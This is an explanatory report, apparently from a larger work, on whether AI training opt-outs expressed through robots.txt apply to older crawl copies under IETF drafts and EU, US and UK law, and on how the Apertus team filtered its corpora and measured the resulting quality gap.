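Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The second line lets crawlers fetch every page, and the third is a request not to use those pages for AI training. A web server could also send the same preference in a header with each page.

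Under section 3.3 of the draft, a crawler applies the robots.txt that is current when it fetches a page. Later updates "do not retroactively apply to resources" (whatever web addresses lead to). A new preference takes effect only after the crawler retrieves the updated robots.txt and then fetches the page again.

This wording comes from the October 2025 version. IETF drafts can change at any time and expire after six months, so the rule is not yet binding. In November 2026, Cooper still described the document as one of the working group's two adopted drafts.

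A practical advantage of the rule is that a crawler can record the preference when it downloads a page, and anyone who later receives the copy can see what the owner wanted on that day. Common Crawl already keeps page headers and robots.txt files, so its future copies could include these preferences. If later changes counted too, everyone who held a copy would have to keep checking the site.

### A complete block leaves the old copies as they were

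The Northport Gazette's robots.txt has blocked CCBot from the whole site since August 2023. CCBot therefore no longer fetches the Gazette's 2016 articles, and the archived copies get no new preference under section 3.3. They keep the status they had in 2016, when the Gazette had expressed no preference about AI.

Adding "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" below the block would not help. Illyes and Thomson limit usage preferences to pages that a crawler may fetch, writing that "no preferences are implied for resources that are disallowed." The Gazette could attach this preference to its old articles only by letting CCBot back in and waiting for it to revisit each one. That could take years, because Common Crawl saves only a sample of most sites each month. Articles that have since moved or disappeared would never get the new preference. The Gazette would also give Common Crawl fresh copies of the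 text it wanted to withhold.

Even then, the status of the 2016 copy would be unclear. Section 3.3 refers to preferences for a "resource", so the Gazette could argue that its refusal now covers every copy from that address. But Illyes and Thomson explain that a preference in the header applies to the content of one message, not to the resource. On that view, a developer could hold two nearly identical copies of an article, one from 2016 without a refusal and one from 2027 with one.

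The companion draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2025), treats a use as "disallowed" if any of several conflicting statements of preference disallows it. This rule would favour leaving out both copies. However, it is meant for statements that reach a developer by different methods or from different parties, and it does not mention statements from different dates. If an owner has stated no preference, the result is "unknown", and each developer decides what to do.

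The non-retroactive rule does not give developers permission to train on old copies. Keller and Thomson write that preferences "do not themselves create rights or prohibitions". They leave enforcement to law, contracts and technical measures, and accept that people may ignore a preference for reasons such as research or preservation. One of their examples is a cultural heritage organisation that gives access to historical web collections. Neither draft stops a developer from applying today's refusals to pages from 2016.

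### The training preference token

The token that Kelley proposed on October 30, 2026 uses the ordinary grammar of robots.txt. If the Gazette wanted to refuse AI training for everything except its press releases, it would write:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

According to Kessler, the draft defines AI training as using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. Looking up a page to answer a user's question, which the industry calls grounding, is a different use, and the token does not opt a site out of it.

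A training crawler that respects the token still requests the page, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. The crawler can therefore keep returning to old addresses and find the new preference there, which avoids part of the problem with a complete block.

#### Existing blocks do not count

Under the draft, a group of rules for all crawlers (marked with an asterisk) never matches the token, so a site that has blocked every crawler for years has expressed no preference about training. Neither has a site that blocks GPTBot by name. Kelley told the IETF's mailing list that no robots.txt file published up to then had expressed such a preference.

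One argument for this choice is that some owners block all crawlers to spare their servers and have no view on AI training. But it also means that no refusal by token can be older than October 30, 2026. A developer that filtered old crawl copies by the token alone would keep the Gazette's articles until the newspaper added the new lines, even though the newspaper had refused GPTBot and CCBot three years earlier. The older, company-specific rules therefore still matter, and OpenAI has promised to keep respecting its own.

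#### Start dates and formal standing

The four companies behind the token have announced different timetables:

| Company | When it will honour the token |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | From February 1, 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months", as of October 30, 2026 |
| Anthropic | It has begun work but given no date |

Abu-Fadel reports that Meta has not committed to the token. Google plans to apply it more broadly than the other companies. If a site refuses training through the token and does not mention Google-Extended, Google will treat Google-Extended as blocked too and remove the site from grounded answers in the Gemini app. The site can avoid this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but Google-Extended also controls training.

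Kelley's document is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF. Cooper says more than 1,000 such drafts are submitted each year. The working group had not yet considered Kelley's draft when the companies announced their support for it. Rijo says the draft expires on May 3, 2027. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that develops standards for publishers, objected that the companies backed the draft before the IETF had finished reviewing it, and that it treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses.

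#### Pages the companies already have

None of the companies promises in its announcement to remove earlier copies. OpenAI does not mention content it has already collected, and neither does Google in the post that Schwartz (2026) quotes at length in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. Sasson reviews both the draft and the companies' plans and reports no rule for stored copies.

Microsoft comes closest to saying whether an opt-out applies to earlier copies. It promises to honour preferences as it crawls, which suggests that a refusal takes effect at its next visit. Its plan for replacing the older NoArchive and NoCache tags, outlined in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026), is similar. Pages with no new preference by March 1, 2027 will count as available for grounding until Microsoft crawls them again.

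The companies should at least notice new refusals soon, because their crawlers request robots.txt often. According to Abu-Fadel, the analytics firm ScalePost tracked more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days and counted about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers. About 1.5 million of these (0.15%) were for robots.txt, which averages up to about 1,000 a day for each property. Once the companies notice a refusal, they could apply it to the pages they already store, but the draft leaves that decision to them.

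### European law: Article 4 of the copyright directive

In the European Union, an opt-out can have legal force. Copyright lets authors and publishers control who may copy their work, but Article 4 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns and other information. Companies may copy works for this purpose without permission if they have lawful access to them.

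The exception in Article 4 does not apply if the rights holder has "expressly reserved" the use. For online content, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of a suitable way to do this, and robots.txt is the one usually proposed. Article 4 also allows whoever made the copies to keep them only as long as text and data mining requires.

The article doesn't state what happens if the reservation comes after the copying. Suppose a developer in Paris downloaded a corpus with the Gazette's articles in the spring of 2023, before the newspaper's opt-out, and wants to train a new model on it in 2025. A second French developer downloads the same corpus for the first time in 2025. If Article 4 covers AI training, the two readings lead to these results:

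| Event | The opt-out binds only later collection | The opt-out binds every later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Download in spring 2023 | Allowed | Allowed |
| New training run in 2025 on the stored corpus | Allowed while the developer still needs the corpus for mining | Needs permission for the Gazette's articles |
| First download by another developer in 2025 | Disputed | Needs permission for the Gazette's articles |

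Developers can make a good argument for the narrower reading. Article 4 lets them keep copies and does not require them to delete earlier ones when a publisher opts out. This permission would be worth little if a publisher could end it at any time by editing a text file. Developers may spend months cleaning a corpus, and if opt-outs applied to earlier copies, they would not know which parts they could still use when training began.

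The broader reading starts from the fact that copyright covers each act of copying separately. Keeping a corpus on a disk does not involve copying it again, but a training run usually does. The developer transfers the corpus to the training machines, may convert it into tokens and store the result, and then loads it into memory piece by piece. On this reading, each of these copies must fall under the exception when the developer makes it, and by 2025 the Gazette has reserved its rights. The condition in Article 4 also refers to the "use" of a work, which is a broader term than collection.

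Developers can reply that some of these copies last only moments. A 2001 EU directive allows transient copies that are an essential part of a technical process, under certain conditions, and publishers cannot opt out of this exception. It may cover a batch of text in a processor's memory, but it is much harder to apply to a full new copy of the corpus that stays on a cluster's disks for weeks. The broader reading therefore seems stronger for new downloads and other lasting copies, and the narrower reading seems stronger for keeping a corpus without copying it again.

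The second developer also can't rely on Article 4's permission to keep copies, because Article 4 can't have authorised Common Crawl's original copy of the Gazette's article. CCBot made that copy in 2016, three years before the directive and five years before member states had to apply it, and Common Crawl is an American organisation. The developer therefore has to justify its own download in 2025, two years after the opt-out. Its best argument would be that it got the article from a public corpus and never saw the Gazette's robots.txt, but Article 4 does not require the publisher to notify each person who copies.

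Article 3 of the directive gives universities more freedom. It lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and publishers cannot opt out. A university could therefore build a corpus in 2025 that includes the Gazette's articles. If a company then downloaded the corpus to train a commercial model, it would generally have to rely on Article 4 for its own copy.

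### What European courts have decided

In the best-known case on the exception, photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit, for downloading one of his photographs from a picture agency's website in 2021. LAION was building the table of image links mentioned earlier, and its software checked whether the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs from collecting its content.

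The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because LAION could rely on the research exception. It suggested in passing that a reservation in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, given what AI systems can understand. The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and held that the general mining exception also covered the download. It took a stricter view of the opt-out than the lower court, finding that Kneschke had not shown that software could have recognised and acted on the agency's wording in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

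Developers can cite this ruling for the principle that the date of copying matters. But it does not settle the dispute about old corpora, because under both readings the reservation in force at the time of a download governs that download. The case concerned one copy made in 2021, so the court did not have to decide whether someone who copied the same picture for a training run in 2025 would need to respect a newer opt-out.

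A reservation can also be too narrow. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court rejected claims by the publisher DPG Media and others against HowardsHome, a news monitoring service. The publishers' robots.txt blocked particular AI crawlers by name, and the court did not accept this as a reservation against HowardsHome. The Gazette has a similar problem because its robots.txt names GPTBot and CCBot but not companies that download a public corpus. A general statement reserving text and data mining rights would put the Gazette in a stronger position than a list of crawler names.

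The date of the opt-out may not matter if a model has memorised the text. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about nine songs whose lyrics OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover those copies. If higher courts agree, a publisher could object to memorised passages even if it had never opted out. Most articles leave no copy that can be recovered from a model, so this would help the Gazette with only part of its archive.

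Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final answer on what an EU directive means. In 2025 a Hungarian court sent it a dispute between the publisher Like Company and Google, asking among other things whether training a chatbot amounts to copying and, if so, whether Article 4 covers it. If training counts as copying, it is easier to argue that each new run must respect the opt-outs in force when it starts.

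### The AI Act and the code of practice

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. This duty applies even if someone else did the crawling. It has covered new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

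Publishers can use this duty to support the broader reading. A provider that trains on Common Crawl's archive hasn't checked each site's robots.txt itself, so a policy for identifying reservations would achieve little unless the provider checked the sites in some other way. But Article 53 relies on the copyright directive to define a reservation and adds no rule about timing. If the directive leaves an old copy lawful, the AI Act probably does too.

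According to the act's preamble, providers should meet this duty wherever they train, but EU copyright law normally covers only copying within the EU. EU regulators could therefore complain about the policy of an American developer that trains in Texas, even if no one could bring a European copyright claim against it. Preambles guide interpretation but do not create obligations by themselves, so companies can contest applying the duty to training outside the EU.

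The code of practice, published in July 2025, turns the duty into more specific commitments. Signatories promise that the crawlers they operate, or have others operate for them, will follow robots.txt. This commitment applies at the time of crawling, so signatories don't have to recheck pages they collected years ago. It also doesn't cover Common Crawl, which collects pages for everyone rather than on behalf of one developer. An earlier draft would have committed signatories to making reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind third-party datasets had followed robots.txt. The final version dropped that measure, which would have applied to datasets others had already collected, but it too concerned only robots.txt at the time of crawling.

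The code also commits signatories to respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs, including those adopted by recognised standards bodies or widely used by rights holders. In the post that Schwartz quotes, Google describes the training preference token as consistent with the code. If the IETF adopts the token or most publishers start using it, the code may already commit companies to the support they now describe as voluntary. If the IETF also keeps section 3.3 of the other draft, developers could cite that section as evidence that respecting a reservation means checking for one when they fetch the content. A court would not have to accept that, since Keller and Thomson leave the applicable law unchanged.

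### The United States: fair use

American copyright law has no counterpart to Article 4. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, none of which is an opt-out: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market or value.

Under the fair use defence, a fair use does not need permission, so the owner's refusal can't make it unlawful. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1994 in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a case about a parody of a pop song, where the music publisher had refused a licence. If the use is unfair, a developer can infringe copyright even though the owner never opted out. Digital Content Next relies on this point in its letter to Common Crawl. OpenAI's promise to honour opt-outs does not mean it accepts a legal duty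 to do so, since it published a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone" on the same day it announced support for the token.

An opt-out can still matter indirectly, through an implied licence, which is permission inferred from someone's conduct. An owner may be able to withdraw such a licence. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued Google for showing stored copies of his web pages. He knew that a tag in the pages would have prevented this but chose not to use it, and a federal court in Nevada treated that choice as permission. In *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that an author had implicitly allowed search engines to show stored copies, but it let part of his claim continue because the companies had allegedly kept showing them after he sued.

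If a developer claims that the Gazette's open website in 2016 amounted to permission to use its old articles, the newspaper can therefore answer that it withdrew that permission in August 2023. This defeats the claim of an implied licence, but the developer can still claim fair use, which does not require the Gazette's permission.

Federal trial judges reached different results on AI training in 2025:

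- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected fair use in February. Ross had used a legal publisher's summaries to train a competing search tool, which did not generate text. Ross took the case to a federal appeals court.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held in June that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files.
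- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

None of these decisions depended on a robots.txt file, but they suggest two ways an opt-out could matter. Alsup judged the library copies separately from the training copies. A court using the same method could accept Common Crawl's copying in 2016 and still ask whether a training run in 2025 was fair. The later opt-out would not decide that question, and pages from an open website are very different from pirated books.

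An opt-out could also be evidence of a licensing market. A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers while selling licences to AI companies can argue that unlicensed training costs it money. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, but Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees for training itself, partly because that reasoning assumes the owner has a right to charge for the use. Whether the opt-out helps the newspaper therefore depends on which approach the court adopts.

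Publishers have also sued under a law against breaking digital locks. Ziff Davis, which owns news and technology sites, claimed that OpenAI violated it by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim because robots.txt does not control access to a site. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. If ignoring the file during a visit does not break this law, neither will training on a copy made before the file changed.

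### The United Kingdom

British law allows copying for text and data analysis only for non-commercial research. A company that copies the Gazette's articles in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, whether it made the copies before or after the newspaper opted out, and even if the newspaper never did. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, similar to the European one. After strong opposition from writers, musicians and publishers, the government said in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option.

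The rule has limited reach because most large models come from elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, in London but dropped its main claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. The Munich court took a different view of memorised lyrics, although the two courts considered different evidence and applied different laws.

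Under new rules from Britain's competition regulator, Google must let publishers remove their content from AI search features and may fine-tune models on that content only with their consent, The Decoder reports. The first version of Google's control works for entire domains, and controls for single pages are due by March 3, 2027, according to PPC Land. The rules apply only to Google, so other developers can still use the same publishers' pages from public crawl archives, subject to copyright law.

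## How is an old training corpus filtered by today's opt-outs, and how much text is removed?

European law leaves open whether developers must apply new opt-outs to old crawl copies, but they can choose to. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich did so with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre when they built Apertus, a family of open language models. The first Apertus models, released in September 2025, have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Fan and colleagues filtered FineWeb-Edu in the same way for their experiments. All seven of them also worked on Apertus, so most of the evidence below comes from one group of researchers.

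### The procedure

The filter works on web addresses and never looks at the text of a page. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe these steps:

1. Rank the web domains in two of Hugging Face's corpora by how much text they supply. FineWeb contains English pages, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages. Take the top million domains from each.
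2. Download the robots.txt of every domain that still responds, as it stood in January 2025.
3. Test the file against a list of AI crawlers.
4. If it blocks any of them, remove the site's pages from all crawls from 2013 to 2024.
5. If no robots.txt is available, keep the pages.

The list has eleven names, including GPTBot, CCBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and the Google-Extended switch, plus the asterisk that stands for all crawlers. It leaves out crawlers that mainly serve AI search, such as Perplexity's.

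If a site blocks even one AI crawler, such as PanguBot from the Chinese company Huawei, the researchers treat this as a refusal of AI training by anyone. This is a broad reading, but a narrow one would have made little sense for Apertus. The Swiss team used copies of the web that others had crawled, so site owners had no Apertus crawler to block.

The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, calls text compliant if the site allowed the crawler's visit at the time and still allows AI training today. CCBot obeys robots.txt, so the text it collects already meets the first condition, and the filter enforces the second.

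Descriptions of the filter differ on how it treats sites that block only some of their pages. The initiative says it removes the whole domain, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues write in one place that it removes the content that robots.txt blocks. The second version is more plausible for rules under the asterisk, which apply to all crawlers. Many sites block all crawlers from a login page or a shopping basket, and excluding every such site would probably have removed far more text than the filter did.

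### The Gazette's articles

In January 2025 the Northport Gazette's robots.txt still contained the three lines from August 2023. The researchers would find the newspaper's domain in their English ranking, download the file and see that it blocks GPTBot and CCBot. They would drop all its articles from 2014 to 2023, even if the Gazette had blocked only GPTBot.

The Gazette's articles would stay in the corpus if the newspaper supplied too little text to rank among the top million domains, because the researchers wouldn't check its robots.txt. The articles would also stay if its server was down when the researchers tried to download the file.

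An opt-out in March 2025 would have come too late for both the first Apertus models and Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5 reused the robots.txt list from January 2025, although the new training data runs to April 28, 2026. If the Gazette had blocked CCBot in March 2025, Common Crawl would have no later articles, but the articles from before March would remain. If it had blocked only GPTBot, Apertus 1.5 could also contain articles that CCBot copied after the opt-out.

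Apertus 1.5 is also trained on images. For two of the image collections, the developers excluded only sites listed as refusing on the old list. They did not check the robots.txt of sites outside the list, so pictures from those sites stayed in the data even if their owners had opted out.

### How much text disappears

The filter removed about 8% of FineWeb-Edu, cutting it from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. It removed five times as many tokens from the multilingual FineWeb-2, cutting it from 47 trillion to 45 trillion, or by about 4%. Most of the text removed from FineWeb-2 was in European languages with a lot of text online.

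Fan and colleagues found the same 8% for FineWeb-Edu, as expected from the same method and corpus. An audit they cite, by Longpre and colleagues, is a better check. It estimated that robots.txt restrictions covered 5–7% of the tokens in three other corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, in April 2024.

Losses vary with the kind of text. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus*, the peer-reviewed version of the report, give the shares of documents that the robots.txt filter removed from three sources:

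- 13.5% of MegaMath-Web, a collection of web pages about mathematics
- 10.2% of DCLM-Edu, another educational corpus in English
- 4.9% of the multilingual web text

Quality filtering removed 73.7% of the documents in the multilingual text, about fifteen times as many as the opt-outs did. Developers already discard most of the web before training, so the loss from opt-outs is comparatively small, although this doesn't show how much the opted-out pages are worth to a model.

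Hernández-Cano and colleagues also counted the removed documents by the crawler that each site blocks. Most sites block several crawlers, so the rows overlap:

| Blocked crawler or switch | English documents | Share of English total | Documents in other languages | Share of multilingual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any on the list | 2,166,674 | 100% | 477,587 | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 1,772,197 | 82% | 357,519 | 75% |
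| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 1,393,308 | 64% | 236,601 | 50% |
| Google-Extended | 1,136,219 | 52% | 183,289 | 38% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 944,635 | 44% | 158,727 | 33% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 805,820 | 37% | 162,312 | 34% |
| Applebot-Extended (Apple) | 719,728 | 33% | 90,969 | 19% |
| Diffbot | 604,731 | 28% | 65,086 | 14% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 396,052 | 18% | 42,473 | 9% |
| AI2Bot (Allen Institute for AI) | 134,445 | 6% | 22,021 | 5% |
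| Cohere's training crawler | 57,226 | 3% | 25,460 | 5% |
| PanguBot (Huawei) | 52,381 | 2% | 20,908 | 4% |

These counts can't cover the whole corpus. The 2.2 million English documents contain about 6.7 billion characters, or less than two billion tokens for typical English text, while the filter removed about 400 billion tokens. The counts probably come from a sample, so the shares are more useful than the totals.

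Sites that block every crawler probably account for little of the removed text. A robots.txt block on all crawlers (`User-agent: *`) normally applies to PanguBot, but only 2% of the removed English documents came from sites that block PanguBot. CCBot also follows these blocks, so a site that has had one for many years has few pages in the archive to remove.

### Old copies and newer ones

The filter removes some pages copied before the site opted out and some copied afterward. If a site now blocks CCBot, and CCBot has obeyed, then CCBot copied all of the site's archived pages before the block, so removing them is strictly retroactive. But a site may block GPTBot and still admit CCBot, which can then copy an article months after the GPTBot block began. Removing that article isn't retroactive, but it treats a refusal addressed to OpenAI as if it applied to everyone.

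Neither Fan and colleagues nor Hernández-Cano and colleagues report the two amounts separately, but the table allows a rough estimate. Sites that block CCBot supplied 64% of the removed English documents and 65% of the text by length. In the other languages, they supplied 50% of the removed documents and 52% of the text.

If these shares hold for the whole corpus, about 5 of the 8 percentage points lost in English are strictly retroactive, and the other 3 come from sites that still allow CCBot. Each group accounts for about 2 points of the multilingual loss. A developer who honoured only blocks against CCBot, because CCBot did the copying, would lose about 5% of the English corpus instead of 8%.

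This split still leaves some old pages in the wrong group. A site that blocked GPTBot in 2023 and never blocked CCBot may have pages in the archive from 2016, years before it blocked any crawler. To sort every page correctly, a researcher would have to compare the date of each copy with the site's past robots.txt files. Common Crawl stores those files with its crawls, so this is possible but laborious.

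### Which sites and topics lose most

Fan and colleagues looked closely at the 50 domains that lost the most documents from FineWeb-Edu. They sorted 25 of them into three groups:

- **News:** ten sites, including bbc.co.uk, theguardian.com, nytimes.com, washingtonpost.com and forbes.com, with about 1 billion tokens in total.
- **Medicine:** nine sites, including webmd.com, healthline.com, biomedcentral.com and jamanetwork.com, with about 10 billion tokens.
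- **Mathematics and science:** six sites, including stackexchange.com, mathworks.com, elsevier.com and scientificamerican.com, with about 1.4 billion tokens.

Filtering removed ten times as much text from the medical sites as from the news sites, although newspapers dominate the public dispute. One likely reason is that FineWeb-Edu favours educational content, which is more common in health guides and research papers than in daily news.

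Together the three groups account for about 12 billion tokens, or 3% of what the filter removed. Nearly all the rest must come from a very large number of less prominent sites. Even so, large suppliers of text opt out more often than small ones. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues that found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens, but only 3.4% of a random sample of domains.

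Fan and colleagues used WebOrganizer, which classifies web pages by topic and format, to compare the mix of content in the two versions of FineWeb-Edu. The mixes look very similar. After filtering, the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell slightly, and the share of personal blogs rose.

A topic can lose a good deal of its text without much change in its share of the corpus. Suppose a topic makes up 10% of a corpus and loses a fifth of its text, while the corpus as a whole shrinks by 8%. The topic's share falls only to 8.7%.

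Topic labels also don't measure reliability. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites 2026 research that found 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A filter based on opt-outs would remove reputable news sites at more than six times the rate of misinformation sites. The average quality of news in the corpus might fall even if news's share of the corpus barely changed. Fan and colleagues did not measure this directly, but they tested how filtering affects a model's resistance to false claims, among other abilities.

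### Text that stays in despite an opt-out

Copies on other websites are the biggest gap the researchers measured in the filter. It reduced the share of documents that match New York Times text by only a quarter, and most of the share also remained for two other sources. For Medical Xpress, a medical news site, the share of documents with a matching run of 50 tokens fell from 0.702% to 0.637%. For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, it fell from 0.539% to 0.348%.

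The surviving matches are of several kinds. The kind that would worry the Gazette is a republished article, such as one blog's copy of a Times article about a quantum computing laboratory run by Google and a NASA-linked corporation.

Medical Xpress often republishes text from other sources. Fan and colleagues cite a Stanford press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome that both Medical Xpress and an Australian health site carried. Medical Xpress's opt-out does not show that Stanford wanted its press release kept out of AI training. Some Stack Exchange matches are older texts that users had quoted there, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and a page from the computer scientist Donald Knuth's Stanford website.

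The match rates therefore overstate how much text remains against its owner's wishes. But they also miss paraphrased content, such as a blog post that retells a Times report in new words.

A developer could search for copies and delete them too, but a simple text match would also delete Knuth's own page because someone had quoted it on Stack Exchange. For this reason, Fan and colleagues consider filtering by address the most practical method. Publishers could still look for copies with a search index like the one presented in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), which covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in the Apertus training data. With access to such an index, the Gazette could search for sentences from its articles and see which other sites supplied them.

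Apertus has a second safeguard for copies that the filter misses. During pretraining, the software skips about one token in fifty when it scores the model's predictions. The model isn't directly trained to predict those tokens, so it is less able to reproduce a long passage word for word. The passage is otherwise used for training as usual.

Other opted-out text stays in because the filter finds no refusal:

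- **Missing files.** The researchers treat an unavailable robots.txt as permission. The 2022 standard is stricter in one case: if a server error prevents a crawler from reading the file, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. A publisher that closed down or moved to a new domain may also have left no file at its old address.
- **Refusals in other places.** Besides firewall blocks, a robots.txt filter misses refusals in a site's terms of use and the "NoAI" tags inside web pages that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) mention.
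- **Names missing from the list.** A site that uses only the new training preference token would count as permitting AI training until someone adds the token to the list.

### Text that goes out by mistake

A domain can change hands, so the filter may apply a new owner's choice to a previous owner's text. Suppose the Gazette had closed in 2020 without ever objecting to AI, and a marketing firm had bought the address and blocked GPTBot in 2024. The filter would remove the newspaper's articles. Conversely, if a newspaper opted out and closed, and a buyer then replaced its robots.txt with one that allows all crawlers, the filter would keep the newspaper's articles. Fetching the file once, in January 2025, would not reveal either change. Older snapshots of robots.txt might help, but they would not always show who owned the site.

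The filter also removes sites whose owners never chose to block AI crawlers. Cloudflare's defaults cause some of these removals, and robots.txt files generated by software cause others. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites an estimate that content management systems and search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files.

Even site owners who block crawlers deliberately can have very different motives. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* names the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde among the outlets that admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and block others. These publishers accept AI training if they are paid for it. The filter still removes their articles, which seems right for a developer who hasn't paid. Removal seems less appropriate for a site that blocked Bytespider because the crawler put too much load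 on its server.

The site's operator may not be the author either. BioMed Central, one of the medical publishers in the top 50, generally publishes research papers under licences that let anyone reuse them with credit. The filter follows the website's robots.txt, so it removes papers even when their authors agreed to reuse. A developer could recover some of these papers from other archives if it checked each paper's licence.

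### Public tools and other developers

Other developers can repeat the filtering without downloading a million robots.txt files. Fan and colleagues have released a program that checks whether a web address is compliant, along with lists of more than 487,000 English and 333,000 multilingual domains that restrict AI crawlers. swiss-ai's *robots-txt* (2025), the project's collection on Hugging Face, provides a label for each document in FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and FineWeb-Edu. It also includes about 792,000 stored robots.txt files, so developers can rerun the test with a different list of crawlers, for example to count only blocks against CCBot.

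Removing every domain on the domain lists could cut much more text than the researchers' filter did. The English list covers almost half of the million domains they started with, but their filter removed only 8% of English tokens. One possible reason for the gap is that a domain is listed if any of its subdomains refuses any of the crawlers. If a company blocks GPTBot on its customer forum but leaves its main site open, the whole domain is still listed. Checking individual addresses, or using the document labels, avoids this extra loss.

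Other developers have honoured opt-outs more narrowly. Fan and colleagues note that Apple respects robots.txt rules against its own crawler, Applebot. That is less than removing old copies of every site that blocks some other company's crawler. StarCoderData, a public code dataset that Apertus also uses, leaves out files whose owners have opted out. This is closer to retroactive removal, but it uses a separate opt-out for code.

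The Swiss National AI Institute's filter covers pages that Common Crawl collected as early as 2013, which goes further than the robots.txt commitment in the EU's code of practice. The institute has not signed the code.

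## How much does model quality fall when opted-out sites are removed?

Fan and colleagues trained small models on FineWeb-Edu with and without the opted-out text, which makes up 8% of the corpus. The average score on ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but they reported that models trained without the text did worse on medical questions, facts stored in tables and lists, and claims written to mislead a model. Most of these differences are one or two percentage points, small enough to be due to chance.

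### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues named the quantity they measured the data compliance gap. For any test, it is a simple subtraction:

```
gap = score of the non-compliant model − score of the compliant model
```

If the non-compliant model answers 34.1% of the questions correctly and the compliant model answers 32.8%, the gap is 1.3 points. A positive gap means that removing the opted-out sites lowered the model's accuracy. The two models must have the same design, size and length of training, so that they differ only in their training data.

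The drop in quality from removing opted-out sites depends on the test, the size of the model and the amount of training. A model that does no worse on school science could still do much worse on medicine.

Fan and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. The exact method trains both models from scratch, which requires a complete training run for every version of the corpus. The second method uses less compute. It trains one model on compliant text and adds removed text back only during the cooldown, the last stretch of pretraining. The result is approximate because the model sees the removed text late and briefly.

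### Ten general tests

For the exact measurement, the researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using the design of Meta's Llama models. They trained a third model on the compliant corpus with a long list of news sites removed as well. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the chance level is what a model would score by guessing:

| Test | Chance | Non-compliant | Compliant | Gap | Compliant, no news sites |
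|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 1.4 | 25.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 1.3 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 0.9 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 0.5 | 70.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 31.8 |
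| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | about 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | −0.7 | 37.2 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | −1.1 | 40.5 |
| Winogrande (which noun a sentence refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | −5.3 | 55.2 |

The non-compliant model averages 42.5 and the compliant model 42.8. Fan and colleagues describe this on their project page as a gap of close to 0% in general knowledge.

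### One test decides which model is ahead

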